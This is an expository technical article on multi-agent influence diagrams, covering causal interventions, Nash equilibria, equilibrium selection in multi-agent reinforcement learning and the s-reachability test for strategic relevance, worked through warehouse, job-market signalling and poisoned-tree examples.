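# Multi-agent influence diagrams and the causal effect of intervening on one agent's policy

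## Background: graphs, interventions, games and learning agents

A multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) is a graph that represents a game, meaning a situation where several agents make decisions and each agent's payoff depends on what the others do. The graph shows what each agent decides, what it knows when it decides, and what its payoff depends on. If the arrows also represent causes, an analyst can use the graph to work out what happens to the whole group when someone outside the game changes how one agent behaves.

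The practical questions are whether someone can steer a team by guiding only one member, and how to measure whether the guidance worked. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) raise the first question in *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using the example of autonomous vehicles at a complex intersection. Instructing every vehicle at once is infeasible, partly because the vehicles have no universal communication protocol. An operator might still tell one car to adjust its speed or yield, and the cars around it could then coordinate based on what it does.

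The natural way to measure the effect of guiding one team member is to compare what the team achieves with the guidance and what it would have achieved without it. This causal comparison is difficult because the other members adapt to the guided one, possibly in more than one stable way. It therefore requires both a theory of interventions and a theory of stable behaviour in games. How the agents learn also matters, since most are programs that learn by trial and error.

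### Bayesian networks and blocked paths

A Bayesian network is a directed graph without loops whose nodes are random variables. Each variable has a probability distribution that depends only on its parents, the variables with an arrow into it. Multiplying these conditional distributions gives the joint distribution of all the variables:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(vᵢ | parents of vᵢ)

Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, illustrate the idea with four variables, and a warehouse gives their graph a concrete reading. Let S be the season (holiday or ordinary), O the volume of orders (heavy or light), T whether the staff work overtime, and Q whether lorries queue at the dock. The season affects orders. Season and orders both affect overtime, since holidays also thin out the staff. Only orders affect the queue. The joint distribution is then

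P(s, o, t, q) = P(s) P(o | s) P(t | s, o) P(q | o)

A full table for four two-valued variables needs 15 numbers. The network needs nine, and the saving grows quickly with the number of variables.

The graph also shows which variables carry information about which others. Information travels along paths, regardless of which way the arrows point, and there are three patterns to know:

- In a chain, such as S → O → Q, the season bears on the queue by way of the orders. Someone who already knows the orders learns nothing more about the queue from the season, so knowing O blocks the path.
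- In a fork, such as T ← O → Q, overtime and queues tend to occur together because heavy orders cause both. Knowing O blocks this path too.
- In a collider, such as S → T ← O, the rule runs the other way. The path is closed by default, and learning T, or anything that T affects, opens it.

The collider behaves differently from the other structures. Suppose the season had no influence on orders, so that the two were independent. An observer who learns that the staff worked overtime, and then that the season is an ordinary one, has reason to think that orders were heavy, because the season doesn't explain the overtime.

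Two variables are "d-separated" by a set of known variables when that set blocks every path between them. Two paths connect overtime and queues in the example, T ← O → Q and T ← S → O → Q. Knowing the season blocks only the second, but knowing the orders blocks both, so overtime and queues are independent given the orders. The test uses only the graph, so the independence holds in every distribution that factorises along it. If a path is open, the variables are dependent in at least one such distribution, but not necessarily in all.

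### Observing a value and setting it

An ordinary Bayesian network supports predictions from observations. Predicting the result of an action requires arrows that represent causes and notation that distinguishes observing a value from setting it. P(T | O = heavy) is the probability of overtime on days when orders happen to be heavy, while P(T | do(O = heavy)) is the probability of overtime when somebody makes the orders heavy, for instance by diverting them from another depot. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the do operator to mark such interventions.

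In an invented example, half of all days fall in the holiday season, and orders are heavy on 80% of holiday days and 20% of ordinary ones. The probability of overtime is 0.9 on a holiday day with heavy orders, 0.5 when only one of these conditions holds, and 0.1 when neither does. If we observe heavy orders, the probability that it is a holiday day rises to 0.8, so the probability of overtime is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. If we instead make orders heavy by diverting them to the warehouse, this does not affect the season. The probability of a holiday day stays at 0.5, and the probability of overtime is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. A manager who took 0.82 as the effect of heavy orders would also be counting the effect of the holiday season.

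An intervention that fixes a variable at a value, as this one does, is a hard intervention. On the graph it cuts every arrow into the variable. A soft intervention instead replaces the variable's conditional distribution with a new one. If the set Y contains the variables on which somebody intervenes, and P′ denotes the new distributions, the joint distribution becomes

P_new(v) = ∏ P′(y | new parents of y) × ∏ P(v | parents of v)

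where the first product runs over the variables in Y and the second over all the others. Everything outside Y keeps its old mechanism. Suppose the warehouse turns away some holiday business, so that orders are heavy on only 50% of holiday days. Orders still respond to the season, but less strongly, and the overall probability of overtime falls from 0.50 to 0.44.

A soft intervention can change which parents a variable has. In one of Hammond and colleagues' examples, it adds an arrow to the graph; in the warehouse, this would be a dock manager who starts to schedule lorries by season. *Credible Bounds for Causal Quantities with Continuous Outcomes* (2026) notes that the only structural restriction is that the graph must remain free of loops. Adding a parent is a natural way to model guidance, because the guided agent still decides based on what it sees and merely has one more input. Liu and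 colleagues base their method, pre-strategy intervention (PSI), on this form of intervention.

Hammond and colleagues treat a hard intervention as a special case of a soft one, in which the new distribution puts all its weight on a single value. *Interventional Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning* (2019) instead requires that a variable under a soft intervention still respond to its original causes, so under that definition neither kind includes the other. The broader definition suits games better, since guidance can range from a mild hint to an order.

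### Best responses and equilibria in a warehouse game

An agent chooses the distribution of its decisions based on its payoff, so nobody can write that distribution down in advance, as they could for the weather or the volume of orders. A small game from Liu and colleagues illustrates this. Two logistics companies, A and B, share a warehouse and use robots to manage their inventory. Each can either optimise space by organising the stock efficiently or prioritise speed by moving items quickly. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

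| | B optimises space | B prioritises speed |
|---|---|---|
| **A optimises space** | 9, 9 | 3, 6 |
| **A prioritises speed** | 6, 3 | 5, 5 |

A best response is a policy that maximises an agent's expected payoff, given the other agents' policies. If B optimises space, A earns 9 by optimising space and 6 by optimising speed, so its best response is space. If B optimises speed, A earns 3 from space and 5 from speed, so its best response is speed. The game is symmetric, so the same holds for B.

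In a Nash equilibrium, every agent plays a best response to the others, so none can gain by changing only its own policy. The table shows two equilibria, one where both companies optimise space and one where both prioritise speed. The mismatched cells are not equilibria, because either company would do better by switching to match the other.

There is also a third equilibrium, in which both companies randomise. Let q be the probability that B optimises space. A's expected payoff is then

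- from space: 9q + 3(1 − q) = 3 + 6q
- from speed: 6q + 5(1 − q) = 5 + q

A company is willing to randomise only if both options give it the same expected payoff, which requires 3 + 6q = 5 + q, so q = 0.4. By symmetry, A also optimises space with probability 0.4. Each company's expected payoff is then 5.4, slightly more than when both always choose speed, even though their choices mismatch 48% of the time.

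### The problem of equilibrium selection

Each company's payoffs in the three equilibria are 9, 5.4 and 5. Both companies prefer the first equilibrium, which is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other outcome makes one of them better off without making the other worse off. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2022) uses the term "no-conflict" for games like this, in which all agents agree on the best outcome. Agreeing on the best outcome doesn't guarantee that the companies reach it, because a company that expects the other to choose speed does best by choosing speed too. The definition of a Nash equilibrium gives no reason to expect one equilibrium over another, which is known as the problem of equilibrium selection.

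Which equilibrium learning agents reach depends on where they start and how they adjust. Christianos and colleagues use the stag hunt, which has the same structure, as an example. Each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both play safe. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3. At the start of training, an agent's choices are close to uniformly random. Against such a partner, the expected payoff is 4 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 2 for cooperating and 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.5 for playing safe. The learner therefore shifts towards playing safe, which makes cooperation less attractive to its partner, and both gradually move to the worse equilibrium, in which neither cooperates.

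The warehouse game is easier for learning agents. Against a uniformly random partner, optimising space earns 6 and prioritising speed 5.5, so agents that start by choosing at random first shift towards the better equilibrium. In policy gradient, a learning method in which each agent adjusts its action probabilities in the direction that raises its own expected payoff, the outcome depends on the starting point. Let p be A's probability of optimising space, and q again B's. The slope of A's payoff in p is (3 + 6q) − (5 + q) = 5q − 2, and the slope of B's payoff in q is 5p − 2. If both follow their slopes in small steps, the difference between p and q shrinks while the distance of p + q from 0.8 grows. The companies therefore end up optimising space if p + q starts above 0.8, and prioritising speed if it starts below. With starting points drawn uniformly at random, 68% lead to the better equilibrium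 and 32% to the worse one.

With other payoffs, agents can reach the better equilibrium much less often. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, write the general stag hunt with four payoffs, a > b ≥ d > c, which in the warehouse are 9, 6, 5 and 3. Their result depends on the ratio ε of a − b, the loss from abandoning a cooperating partner, to d − c, the loss from cooperating alone. They prove that when ε is between 0 and 1, policy gradient from a uniformly random start reaches the better equilibrium with probability at most 1 − 1/(1 + ε)². For a = 4, b = 3, d = 1 and c = −10 the bound is about 16%, and for c = −100 it is about 2%. In their experiments with a standard policy-gradient algorithm, at values of c from −5 down to −100, agents rarely found the better equilibrium, and did so less often as c fell. In the warehouse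 ε is 1.5, so the theorem does not apply, which fits the milder result above.

Which equilibrium agents reach depends on the learning rule as well as the payoffs. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares two learning rules in a two-stage stag hunt. Under log-linear learning, in which agents usually play a best response and occasionally err, the agents settled on the safe equilibrium as the errors became rare. Under a rule designed to favour Pareto-optimal outcomes, they settled on the cooperative one. Measuring the effect of guidance in a game with several equilibria therefore requires knowing, or assuming, something about which equilibrium the agents would have reached without it.

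### Reinforcement learning with several agents

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward over time. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describes the standard cooperative setting, in which every agent chooses an action at each step based on its own past observations and actions, and the team receives a single shared reward. Sharing the reward removes conflicts of interest but does not remove the selection problem. If the two warehouse companies shared the sum of their payoffs, the reward would be 18 if both chose space, 10 if both chose speed, and 9 if their choices differed. Both choosing speed would still be an equilibrium, but a much easier one to avoid, because only 2% of random starts would lead to it by the same calculation as before. Tang and colleagues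 found reward sharing insufficient in more complex games that unfold over time.

The simplest way to train a team is independent learning, in which each agent runs a single-agent algorithm and treats the others as part of its environment. In independent Q-learning, each agent keeps an estimate Q(h, a) of the total future reward from taking action a after history h. After each step it moves that estimate towards r + γ max Q(h′, a′), the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. This works if the other agents' policies stay fixed. But they are usually learning too, so each agent's environment keeps changing (non-stationarity) and its estimates may never converge. Amato points out that agents can still fail to coordinate even when their estimates do converge. Suppose two robots meet in an aisle and can pass if both keep left or both keep right. Each robot correctly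 values left and right equally, so it cannot tell from its estimates which side the other will take.

Centralised training with decentralised execution addresses part of this. During training, usually in a simulator, the algorithm may use the full state and every agent's actions; afterwards, each agent acts only on what it observes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the dominant approach to cooperative problems. Some algorithms of this kind, such as MAPPO, train each agent's policy using a central "critic" that estimates value from the full state. Others, such as VDN and QMIX, learn a value function for each agent and combine these into a value for the team.

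Christianos and colleagues report that teams trained centrally with QMIX or MAPPO tend to converge to inferior equilibria, which they attribute to the agents' near-random behaviour early in training. In their algorithm, each agent learns as though the others will choose the actions that are best for it. In the stag hunt, this raises the apparent value of cooperating from 2 to 4, above the value of 3 for playing safe, so the agents cooperate. This remedy requires changing how every agent learns, so an operator who can change only one agent cannot use it.

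## How a multi-agent influence diagram represents a game

An operator who can change only one agent needs to know which other agents will notice the change and whose payoffs it affects. A MAID records both what each agent has seen by the time it chooses and how the agents' choices affect payoffs. The payoff table for the two warehouse companies lists only the payoffs for each combination of choices.

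### From one decision-maker to several

Influence diagrams were first designed for a single decision-maker. The decision analysts Ronald Howard and James Matheson developed them in the 1970s and 1980s as an alternative to decision trees, which grow exponentially because they branch at every choice and chance event. An influence diagram is a Bayesian network with two extra kinds of node, one for decisions and one for payoffs. Ross Shachter recognised in 1986 that the idea could extend to several agents, but little work followed for some years. Koller and Milch worked out the extension in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (2001) and published a journal version under the same title in 2003.

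Multi-agent influence diagrams were introduced to make equilibria easier to compute. Standard algorithms work on a payoff table or a game tree, and both become too large to handle when a game has many decisions. Hammond and colleagues later used the diagrams to answer causal questions.

### The parts of a diagram

A MAID consists of a set of agents and a directed graph without loops. Every node in the graph is a variable of one of three kinds:

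- A chance variable (a circle or oval) is something that no agent chooses, such as the season. The MAID specifies its probability distribution given its parents.
- A decision variable (a rectangle) belongs to one agent, who chooses its value. Its parents are the variables whose values the agent knows when it chooses. The MAID specifies the options but no probabilities.
- A utility variable (a diamond) belongs to one agent and has a number as its value, which depends on its parents. An agent can have several utility variables, and its payoff is their sum.

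An arrow into a chance or utility variable means that the variable depends on the one the arrow comes from, while an arrow into a decision means that the agent sees that variable when it decides. Without such an arrow, the agent does not see the variable, although it may be able to infer something about it from what it does see.

Utility variables have no children, so no decision can depend directly on a payoff. If a company learns its first-quarter earnings before it plans the second quarter, the modeller has to represent those earnings with a chance variable as well as a utility variable.

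The diagram of the game between the warehouse companies has two decisions and two utility variables, with an arrow from each decision to each utility variable. The companies choose at the same time, so no arrow connects the decisions. If company B could see A's choice first, the diagram would need one more arrow, from A's decision to B's. The payoffs would stay the same, but instead of a single probability of optimising space, B would have to choose one for when A optimises space and another for when A prioritises speed.

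Those probabilities make up B's decision rule. In general, a decision rule π_D(d | parents of D) gives the probability of each action d for every combination of values that the agent might observe. A policy collects all the rules of one agent, and a policy profile π collects the policies of all agents. A decision rule has exactly the same form as the conditional distribution of a chance variable. Once every decision has a rule, the MAID is therefore an ordinary Bayesian network, with the joint distribution

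P^π(v) = ∏ P(v | parents of v) × ∏ π_D(d | parents of D)

where the first product runs over the chance and utility variables and the second over the decisions. If only one agent's rules are fixed, its decisions become chance variables, and what remains is a smaller game among the other agents.

The expected payoff of agent i is the sum of the expected values of its utility variables under this distribution:

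EU_i(π) = Σ E_π[U], summed over the utility variables U of agent i

A policy profile is a Nash equilibrium if, for every agent i and every alternative policy π′_i,

EU_i(π_i, π_−i) ≥ EU_i(π′_i, π_−i)

where π_−i stands for the policies of all the other agents. This is the same condition as in the warehouse game, except that each agent now chooses a full set of rules and not just one probability.

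Nothing in these definitions requires the arrows between chance variables to represent causes. A MAID whose arrows are all causal is a causal game.

### The job-market game

Hammond and colleagues illustrate MAIDs with a version of Michael Spence's 1973 model of education as a signal to employers. A worker is either hard-working or lazy, and knows which. The worker decides whether to go to university, and a firm then decides whether to offer the worker a job. The firm wants to hire hard-working people, but its automated hiring system has data only on the worker's education.

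A job adds 5 to the worker's payoff. Going to university subtracts 1 if the worker is hard-working and 2 if the worker is lazy. The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard-working person and loses 2 from hiring a lazy one. If it rejects a hard-working person, it loses 1 for the missed opportunity. In each cell of this table, the worker's payoff comes first.

| Worker | University? | Firm offers a job | Firm rejects |
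|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-working | yes | 4, 3 | −1, −1 |
| Hard-working | no | 5, 3 | 0, −1 |
| Lazy | yes | 3, −2 | −2, 0 |
| Lazy | no | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

The diagram has five variables: the worker's temperament T (chance), the education decision E (the worker's), the job decision J (the firm's), and the payoffs W of the worker and F of the firm. Seven arrows connect them:

- T → E, because the worker knows their own temperament
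- E → J, because the firm sees the worker's education
- T → W, E → W and J → W, because all three affect the worker's payoff
- T → F and J → F, because the firm's payoff depends on whom it hires

The diagram has no arrow from T to J because the firm does not know the worker's temperament. It also has no arrow from E to F because a degree does not make anyone more productive in this game. The firm cares about education only as a clue to temperament.

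The joint distribution is

P^π(t, e, j, w, f) = P(t) π_E(e | t) π_J(j | e) P(w | t, e, j) P(f | t, j)

Some conclusions follow from the graph alone. Conditioning on E blocks every path between T and J, so someone who knows a worker's education learns nothing more about the worker's temperament from the firm's hiring decision. This holds for every policy profile, whether or not it is an equilibrium.

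### Three kinds of equilibrium

Suppose that the two temperaments are equally likely. Let m be the probability that the worker is hard-working, given the education that the firm sees. An offer earns the firm 3m − 2(1 − m) = 5m − 2 on average, and a rejection earns −m. The firm therefore prefers to make an offer if m is above 1/3 and to reject if m is below 1/3, and is indifferent if m equals 1/3.

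The worker's choice depends on how much a degree improves the chance of a job offer. Let r be the probability that the firm makes an offer to a graduate, and s the probability that it makes one to a non-graduate. A hard-working person expects a payoff of 5r − 1 with university and 5s without it, and so prefers university if r − s is above 0.2. A lazy person expects 5r − 2 with university and 5s without it, and so prefers university only if r − s is above 0.4.

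If r − s is below 0.2, neither type goes to university. The firm then sees only applicants without a degree, half of whom are hard-working, and offers them all a job, so s = 1. A degree cannot raise a worker's chance of an offer any further, so nobody has a reason to study. The firm never meets a graduate in this equilibrium, so r can take any value. The worker's payoff is 5.

**Everyone studies.** If r − s is above 0.4, both types go to university. Half of the graduates are hard-working, so the firm hires them all and r = 1. This is an equilibrium as long as the firm offers jobs to non-graduates with probability at most 0.6. At exactly 0.6, a lazy person is indifferent and can still choose to study. A hard-working person gets 4 and a lazy one 3, an average of 7/2.

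**Some hard-working people study.** If r − s is exactly 0.2, lazy people stay away from university and hard-working people are indifferent. Suppose a hard-working person studies with probability a > 0. Every graduate is then hard-working, so r = 1 and s = 0.8. The firm is willing to randomise over non-graduates only if exactly a third of them are hard-working. That share is (1 − a)/(2 − a), which equals 1/3 when a = 1/2. Hard-working people get a payoff of 4 with or without a degree. Lazy people also get 4, because they get a job worth 5 with probability 0.8.

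No other values of r − s give an equilibrium. Between 0.2 and 0.4, all hard-working people would study and no lazy people would. The firm would then hire every graduate and nobody else, raising r − s to 1, and lazy people would study too. At exactly 0.4, a lazy person might study only some of the time. Every non-graduate would then be lazy, so s would be 0 and r would have to be 0.4. But the firm would want to hire every graduate, which would make r equal to 1.

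| Equilibrium | Hard-working worker studies | Lazy worker studies | Offer to graduate | Offer to non-graduate | Worker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody studies | never | never | any probability | always | 5 |
| Some study | half the time | never | always | 80% of the time | 4 |
| Everyone studies | always | always | always | at most 60% of the time | 7/2 |

The firm's expected payoff is 1/2 in every equilibrium. When nobody studies or everyone does, the firm hires everybody, and its expected payoff is the average of 3 and −2. When some study, it earns 3 from each of the quarter of workers who have degrees and loses an average of 1/3 on each of the rest. The choice of equilibrium therefore affects only the worker's expected payoff, but the worker cannot bring about the best equilibrium alone. If the firm hires all graduates but few non-graduates, the worker's best response is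 to go to university.

The baseline is therefore uncertain, as in the warehouse game, so a change to the worker's policy can look beneficial or harmful depending on which of the three payoffs it is compared with.

### What a game tree shows and what a diagram shows

The more common way to draw a game with several steps is a game tree, which game theorists call the extensive form. The tree for the job market starts with a chance node for the worker's temperament. Each of its two branches leads to a node where the worker chooses, and each worker node leads to two nodes where the firm chooses. The tree's eight leaves show the payoffs in the table above.

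A game tree represents ignorance through information sets, which are groups of nodes that the deciding agent cannot tell apart. The firm has four nodes in two information sets, one for graduates and one for non-graduates. Each set contains a node for a hard-working worker and a node for a lazy one, and the firm must act the same way at both.

A reader can follow any single history of the game through the tree to its payoffs, but the dependencies between variables are harder to see than in the MAID. To find out that education does not directly affect the firm's payoff, the reader has to compare the tree's leaves, while in the MAID a missing arrow shows this. The worker's decision about university also appears twice in the tree, once for each temperament, but only once in the MAID. This is convenient for studying interventions, because changing the worker's rule means changing one variable.

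A MAID can be far smaller than the equivalent game tree. Each of its variables needs an entry for every combination of the variable's parents' values, whereas a tree needs a separate node for every possible history, even when histories differ only in details irrelevant to the current choice.

Koller and Milch use the example of a road being built from north to south through empty land. Each of n agents owns a plot along the road and decides what to build there when the road reaches it. The owner has private information about the land and sees what stands on the two plots immediately to the north, one on each side of the road. The owner's payoff depends on this information, on what they build, and on what their neighbours to the north, south and across the road build.

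The MAID has n chance variables and n decisions, and no decision has more than three parents, so its size grows in proportion to n. A tree has to branch on all 2n variables. If each variable has three possible values, the tree has 3^(2n) leaves:

- With 4 agents there are 6,561 leaves. A table with a row or column for every deterministic policy would be far larger still, with 3^60 entries, or about 4 × 10^28.
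- With 34 agents there are 3^68 leaves, or about 3 × 10^32. In the MAID, each payoff depends on at most five three-valued variables, so 34 tables of at most 243 entries contain all the payoffs, 8,262 numbers at most.

Koller and Milch found an equilibrium of the 34-agent game in about an hour and 21 minutes. They used the graph to work out which decisions depend on which, split the game into pairs of facing plots, and solved the pairs one after another. A compact diagram alone would not have been enough, since a general-purpose solver would still have had to expand it into the full tree.

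Game trees work better than MAIDs when different histories contain different events. Suppose two companies take turns deciding whether to end a contract, for up to 20 turns, and the game stops as soon as one of them ends it. The tree has 21 leaves. A simple MAID has 20 two-valued decisions, and a payoff table that depends on all of them has 2^20 rows, or more than a million, nearly all of which describe choices after the contract has ended. Koller and Milch acknowledge this weakness. One remedy is to store each variable's distribution as a small tree instead of a table, so that a MAID never needs more space than the game tree. Game trees are still more natural when the direction of dependence varies, so that A responds to B in some histories and B responds to A in others.

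### Converting one into the other

To turn a MAID into a tree, the modeller orders the variables so that each comes after its parents. The tree then branches on each variable in turn. It needs to include only the decisions and the variables that some agent observes, because the modeller can average over the rest when computing the payoffs at the leaves. Two nodes for the same decision go into the same information set if their histories agree on all the parents of that decision. In the job market, the order is T, E, J. The firm's two graduate nodes agree on E, the only parent of J, so they are in the same information set. Some MAIDs allow several orders and thus several trees, but every policy profile gives the same payoffs in all of them.

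Converting a game tree into a MAID requires information that the tree does not contain. For example, the job-market tree does not show that the worker's two nodes represent the same decision. A modeller who doesn't know this could create a separate decision variable for each information set, ending up with four instead of two. Hammond and colleagues ask the modeller to sort the nodes into "intervention sets", each of which becomes one variable. All nodes in a set must have the same number of branches, no history may pass through a set twice, and every history that reaches a set must have passed through the same earlier sets. Given such a grouping, their procedure produces exactly one MAID.

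The new MAID can contain combinations of observations that never occur in the tree. An agent's rules for those combinations have no effect on the outcome, so policies that differ only in those rules count as the same.

Hammond and colleagues prove that converting a MAID to a game tree, or a tree to a MAID, preserves both Nash equilibria and trembling-hand perfect equilibria. The latter remain stable when every agent has a tiny probability of choosing any action by mistake. For subgame-perfect equilibria, the result holds only from the MAID to the tree. In these equilibria, the agents play a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, which is a part of the game that can be analysed separately from the rest. This rules out threats that an agent would have no reason to carry out.

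The asymmetry arises because a MAID can have more subgames than the corresponding tree. In a variant that Hammond and colleagues describe, the firm cares only about whether the worker has a degree. Suppose, for illustration, that the firm gains 3 from hiring a graduate, loses 2 from hiring a non-graduate and loses 1 from rejecting a graduate, while the worker's payoffs stay the same. In one Nash equilibrium, the firm rejects everyone and nobody studies. The policy of rejecting graduates doesn't reduce the firm's payoff when there are none, but if a graduate did apply, the firm would do better to hire them.

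In the tree, the firm's decision about a graduate is not a subgame, because its information set spans the branches for hard-working and lazy workers. The only subgame is the whole game, so the equilibrium is subgame-perfect. In the MAID, temperament no longer has an arrow to the firm's payoff, so the firm's decision and payoff form a subgame once the education is known. The firm's rule is not optimal in that subgame, so the equilibrium is not subgame-perfect in the MAID. If the firm instead hires graduates and rejects everyone else, both types of worker go to university.

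### When an equilibrium is certain to exist

John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if agents can use mixed policies. An agent with a mixed policy chooses a complete plan at random before the game starts and then follows it, whereas an agent with decision rules randomises separately at each decision. Suppose an agent has to turn left or right twice and cannot remember its first turn when it makes the second. With a mixed policy, it can flip a coin in advance between "left both times" and "right both times". If it uses decision rules and randomises each turn, it cannot ensure that the two turns match. Some games therefore have an equilibrium in mixed policies but none in decision rules, and Hammond and colleagues give an example with two agents.

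An agent has perfect recall if it never forgets what it did or what it knew. Formally, its decisions can be ordered D₁, …, D_m so that each earlier decision and all its parents are parents of every later one. If every agent in a MAID has perfect recall, at least one equilibrium in decision rules exists.

One of Koller and Milch's examples shows what perfect recall requires. Alice is thinking of building a patio, but a tree in her neighbour Bob's garden blocks her view of the sea. She first decides whether to poison the tree. Bob can see whether the tree looks sick, but not why, and decides whether to call a tree doctor. Alice sees whether the doctor comes and then decides whether to build the patio. She has perfect recall only if an arrow runs from her poisoning decision to her patio decision. Bob makes only one decision, so he has perfect recall automatically, as do the worker and the firm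 in the job market.

Sufficient recall, a weaker condition than perfect recall, also guarantees an equilibrium in decision rules. An agent has sufficient recall if the relevance graph, restricted to that agent's decisions, has no cycles. The relevance graph has an arrow from one decision to another if the best rule at the second can depend on the rule at the first.

Suppose a warehouse manager sees the season and sets the amount of overtime. Later, the manager schedules the lorries, remembering the overtime but not the season, and so has imperfect recall. If the manager's payoff depends only on the overtime and the schedule, forgetting the season does not reduce the payoff the manager can achieve, because the best schedule for a given amount of overtime is the same whatever rule produced it. The best overtime rule depends on the scheduling rule, but not vice versa, so the dependence between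 the two rules is not cyclic.

If the payoff also depends on the season, which the manager has forgotten, the amount of overtime becomes a clue to the season. What the manager can infer from it depends on the overtime rule, so each rule now depends on the other. The manager no longer has sufficient recall, so the guarantee no longer holds.

The weaker condition is useful because perfect recall makes decision rules very large in long games. Suppose an agent makes one two-valued observation and then one two-valued choice at each of ten steps. With perfect recall, its last decision has 19 parents (ten observations and nine earlier choices), so its decision rule must cover 2^19 = 524,288 combinations. If the older observations and choices don't affect later payoffs, the modeller can leave out many of the arrows from them to later decisions and still guarantee that an equilibrium exists.

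## Which decisions depend on which

When an operator changes one agent's decision rule, only some of the other agents have a reason to change their own. The relevance graph, which is used to define sufficient recall, shows which ones. An analyst can read this graph off the influence diagram before solving the game, then use it to solve the game in pieces.

### Strategic relevance

A decision D′ is strategically relevant to a decision D if the best rule at D can depend on the rule at D′. Koller and Milch formally define D′ as relevant to D if some rule at D is optimal under one policy profile but not under another that differs only in the rule at D′. A rule at D is optimal if it maximises the expected payoff of the agent who makes that decision while all other rules stay fixed.

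In the warehouse game, each company does best to match the other, so each decision is relevant to the other.

Observations that never occur complicate the definition so far. Take the variant of the job market in which the firm cares only about the degree. "Reject everyone" is an optimal rule if nobody studies, because the firm never meets a graduate, but it is a bad rule if everyone studies. By this definition, the worker's decision would be relevant to the firm's, even though the firm does best to hire graduates and reject everyone else whatever the worker does.

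Hammond and colleagues' definition has a further condition that excludes rules that fail only at observations with probability zero. "Reject everyone" fails only in how it treats graduates, whom the firm never meets under the first profile. Correcting only that part gives a rule that is optimal under both profiles, so the worker's decision does not count as relevant.

### A test on the graph

Koller and Milch's test for relevance, called s-reachability, needs only the diagram. It starts from what an agent has to work out in order to choose well. Once the agent has observed the values of D's parents, its best action d is the one that maximises

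Σ E[U | d, parents of D], summed over the agent's utility variables U downstream of D

The choice at D cannot change the agent's other utility variables, so they can be ignored. The rule at D′ matters only if it can change this conditional expectation.

To test whether the decision rule at D′ can affect the best choice at D, we add a new parent R to D′. The value of R is the rule that the other agent follows at D′. D′ is s-reachable from D if, given D and its parents, an unblocked path runs from R to a utility variable that belongs to D's agent and is downstream of D. The usual rules for chains, forks and colliders determine which paths are unblocked.

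Koller and Milch prove that the test is sound, meaning that if D′ is not s-reachable from D, then D′ is not relevant to D in any game with that diagram. They also prove that it is complete, meaning that if D′ is s-reachable from D, then D′ is relevant to D in at least one game with that diagram, though perhaps not in the game being analyzed.

Suppose that a warehouse company earned 6 instead of 3 when it was the only one to optimise space. If the other company optimised space, it would earn 9 from space and 6 from speed. If the other optimised speed, it would earn 6 from space and 5 from speed. Optimising space would be best in either case, so neither decision would depend on the other. The test would still give a dependence in both directions, because the diagram would have the same arrows, and no test that uses only the arrows can tell the two games apart.

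A standard algorithm finds every decision that is s-reachable from a given one in time proportional to the number of variables, so building the whole relevance graph takes at most quadratic time.

Papers differ on which way to draw the arrows of this graph. Here an arrow runs from the relevant decision to the one that depends on it, as in Hammond and colleagues' paper on causality. Koller and Milch used the opposite direction in 2001, then reversed it in their journal version. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) returns to the 2001 direction. A reader who moves between these papers should check the direction first, since misreading it reverses the order in which to solve the game.

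### The test in the job market

The worker chooses education E knowing their temperament T, and W is their only payoff downstream of E. To test whether the firm's rule matters to this choice, we attach R to the job decision J. The path R → J → W is a chain, and the worker doesn't know J when choosing E, so the path is open. The firm's decision is therefore relevant to the worker's, as expected, since a degree is worthwhile only if it improves the chance of an offer.

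The firm chooses J knowing E, and its payoff is F. Now R goes on E, and there are three kinds of path to check:

- R → E → J → F is a chain through E. The firm knows E, so the path is blocked.
- R → E ← T → F has a collider at E. Knowing E opens it, and the firm doesn't know T, so the whole path is open.
- Every other path has a collider at W, which the firm has not observed, so these are all blocked.

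One open path is enough, so the worker's decision is relevant to the firm's. The firm sees the degree but has to know the worker's rule to interpret it. If only hard-working people study, every graduate is hard-working. If everyone studies, a degree doesn't help the firm tell whether an applicant is hard-working, and if only lazy people studied, every graduate would be lazy. With the payoffs given earlier, the firm would hire a graduate in the first two cases and reject one in the third. The relevance graph therefore has arrows in both directions between E and J.

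In the variant, the firm's payoff depends on education instead of temperament, so an arrow E → F replaces T → F. This removes the path that was open. The new path, R → E → F, is a chain that is blocked at E because the firm knows E. Every path from R to F is now blocked, so the firm's decision no longer depends on the worker's rule. The worker's decision still depends on the firm's, so a single arrow remains, from J to E.

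The order of moves is thus a poor guide to which decisions depend on which. Koller and Milch illustrate this with five small games in which agents a and b each make one decision.

| Game | a's decision depends on b's | b's decision depends on a's |
|---|---|---|
| b sees a's action, and both actions affect both payoffs | yes | no |
| b sees only a chance event that a's action influences, and b's payoff depends on that event but not directly on the action | yes | no |
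| Neither sees the other's action, and both actions affect both payoffs | yes | yes |
| Neither sees the other's action, and b's action does not affect a's payoff | no | yes |
| a sees a card and bets; b sees only the bet; the card and both bets affect both payoffs | yes | yes |

The card game has the same structure as the original job market. In both, the second agent sees an action that is also a clue to something hidden.

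### The poisoned tree

Koller and Milch's story of Alice and Bob has three decisions: the poisoning, Bob's call to the tree doctor, and the patio. Sickness and the doctor's treatment both affect whether the tree dies. Bob cares about the tree and the doctor's fee, and Alice about the view from her patio and the cost of the poisoning. The test gives these results:

- **Bob's call** depends on neither of Alice's decisions. Poison affects the tree's survival only by making it sick, and Bob can see whether it is sick, which blocks the path. The patio affects only Alice's payoff.
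- **Alice's patio decision** depends on Bob's rule. She sees whether the doctor came, which is a collider between Bob's rule and the tree's sickness. The visit is a clue to the tree's health, and how good a clue depends on when Bob calls. Her own earlier rule is irrelevant, because she remembers whether she poisoned the tree.
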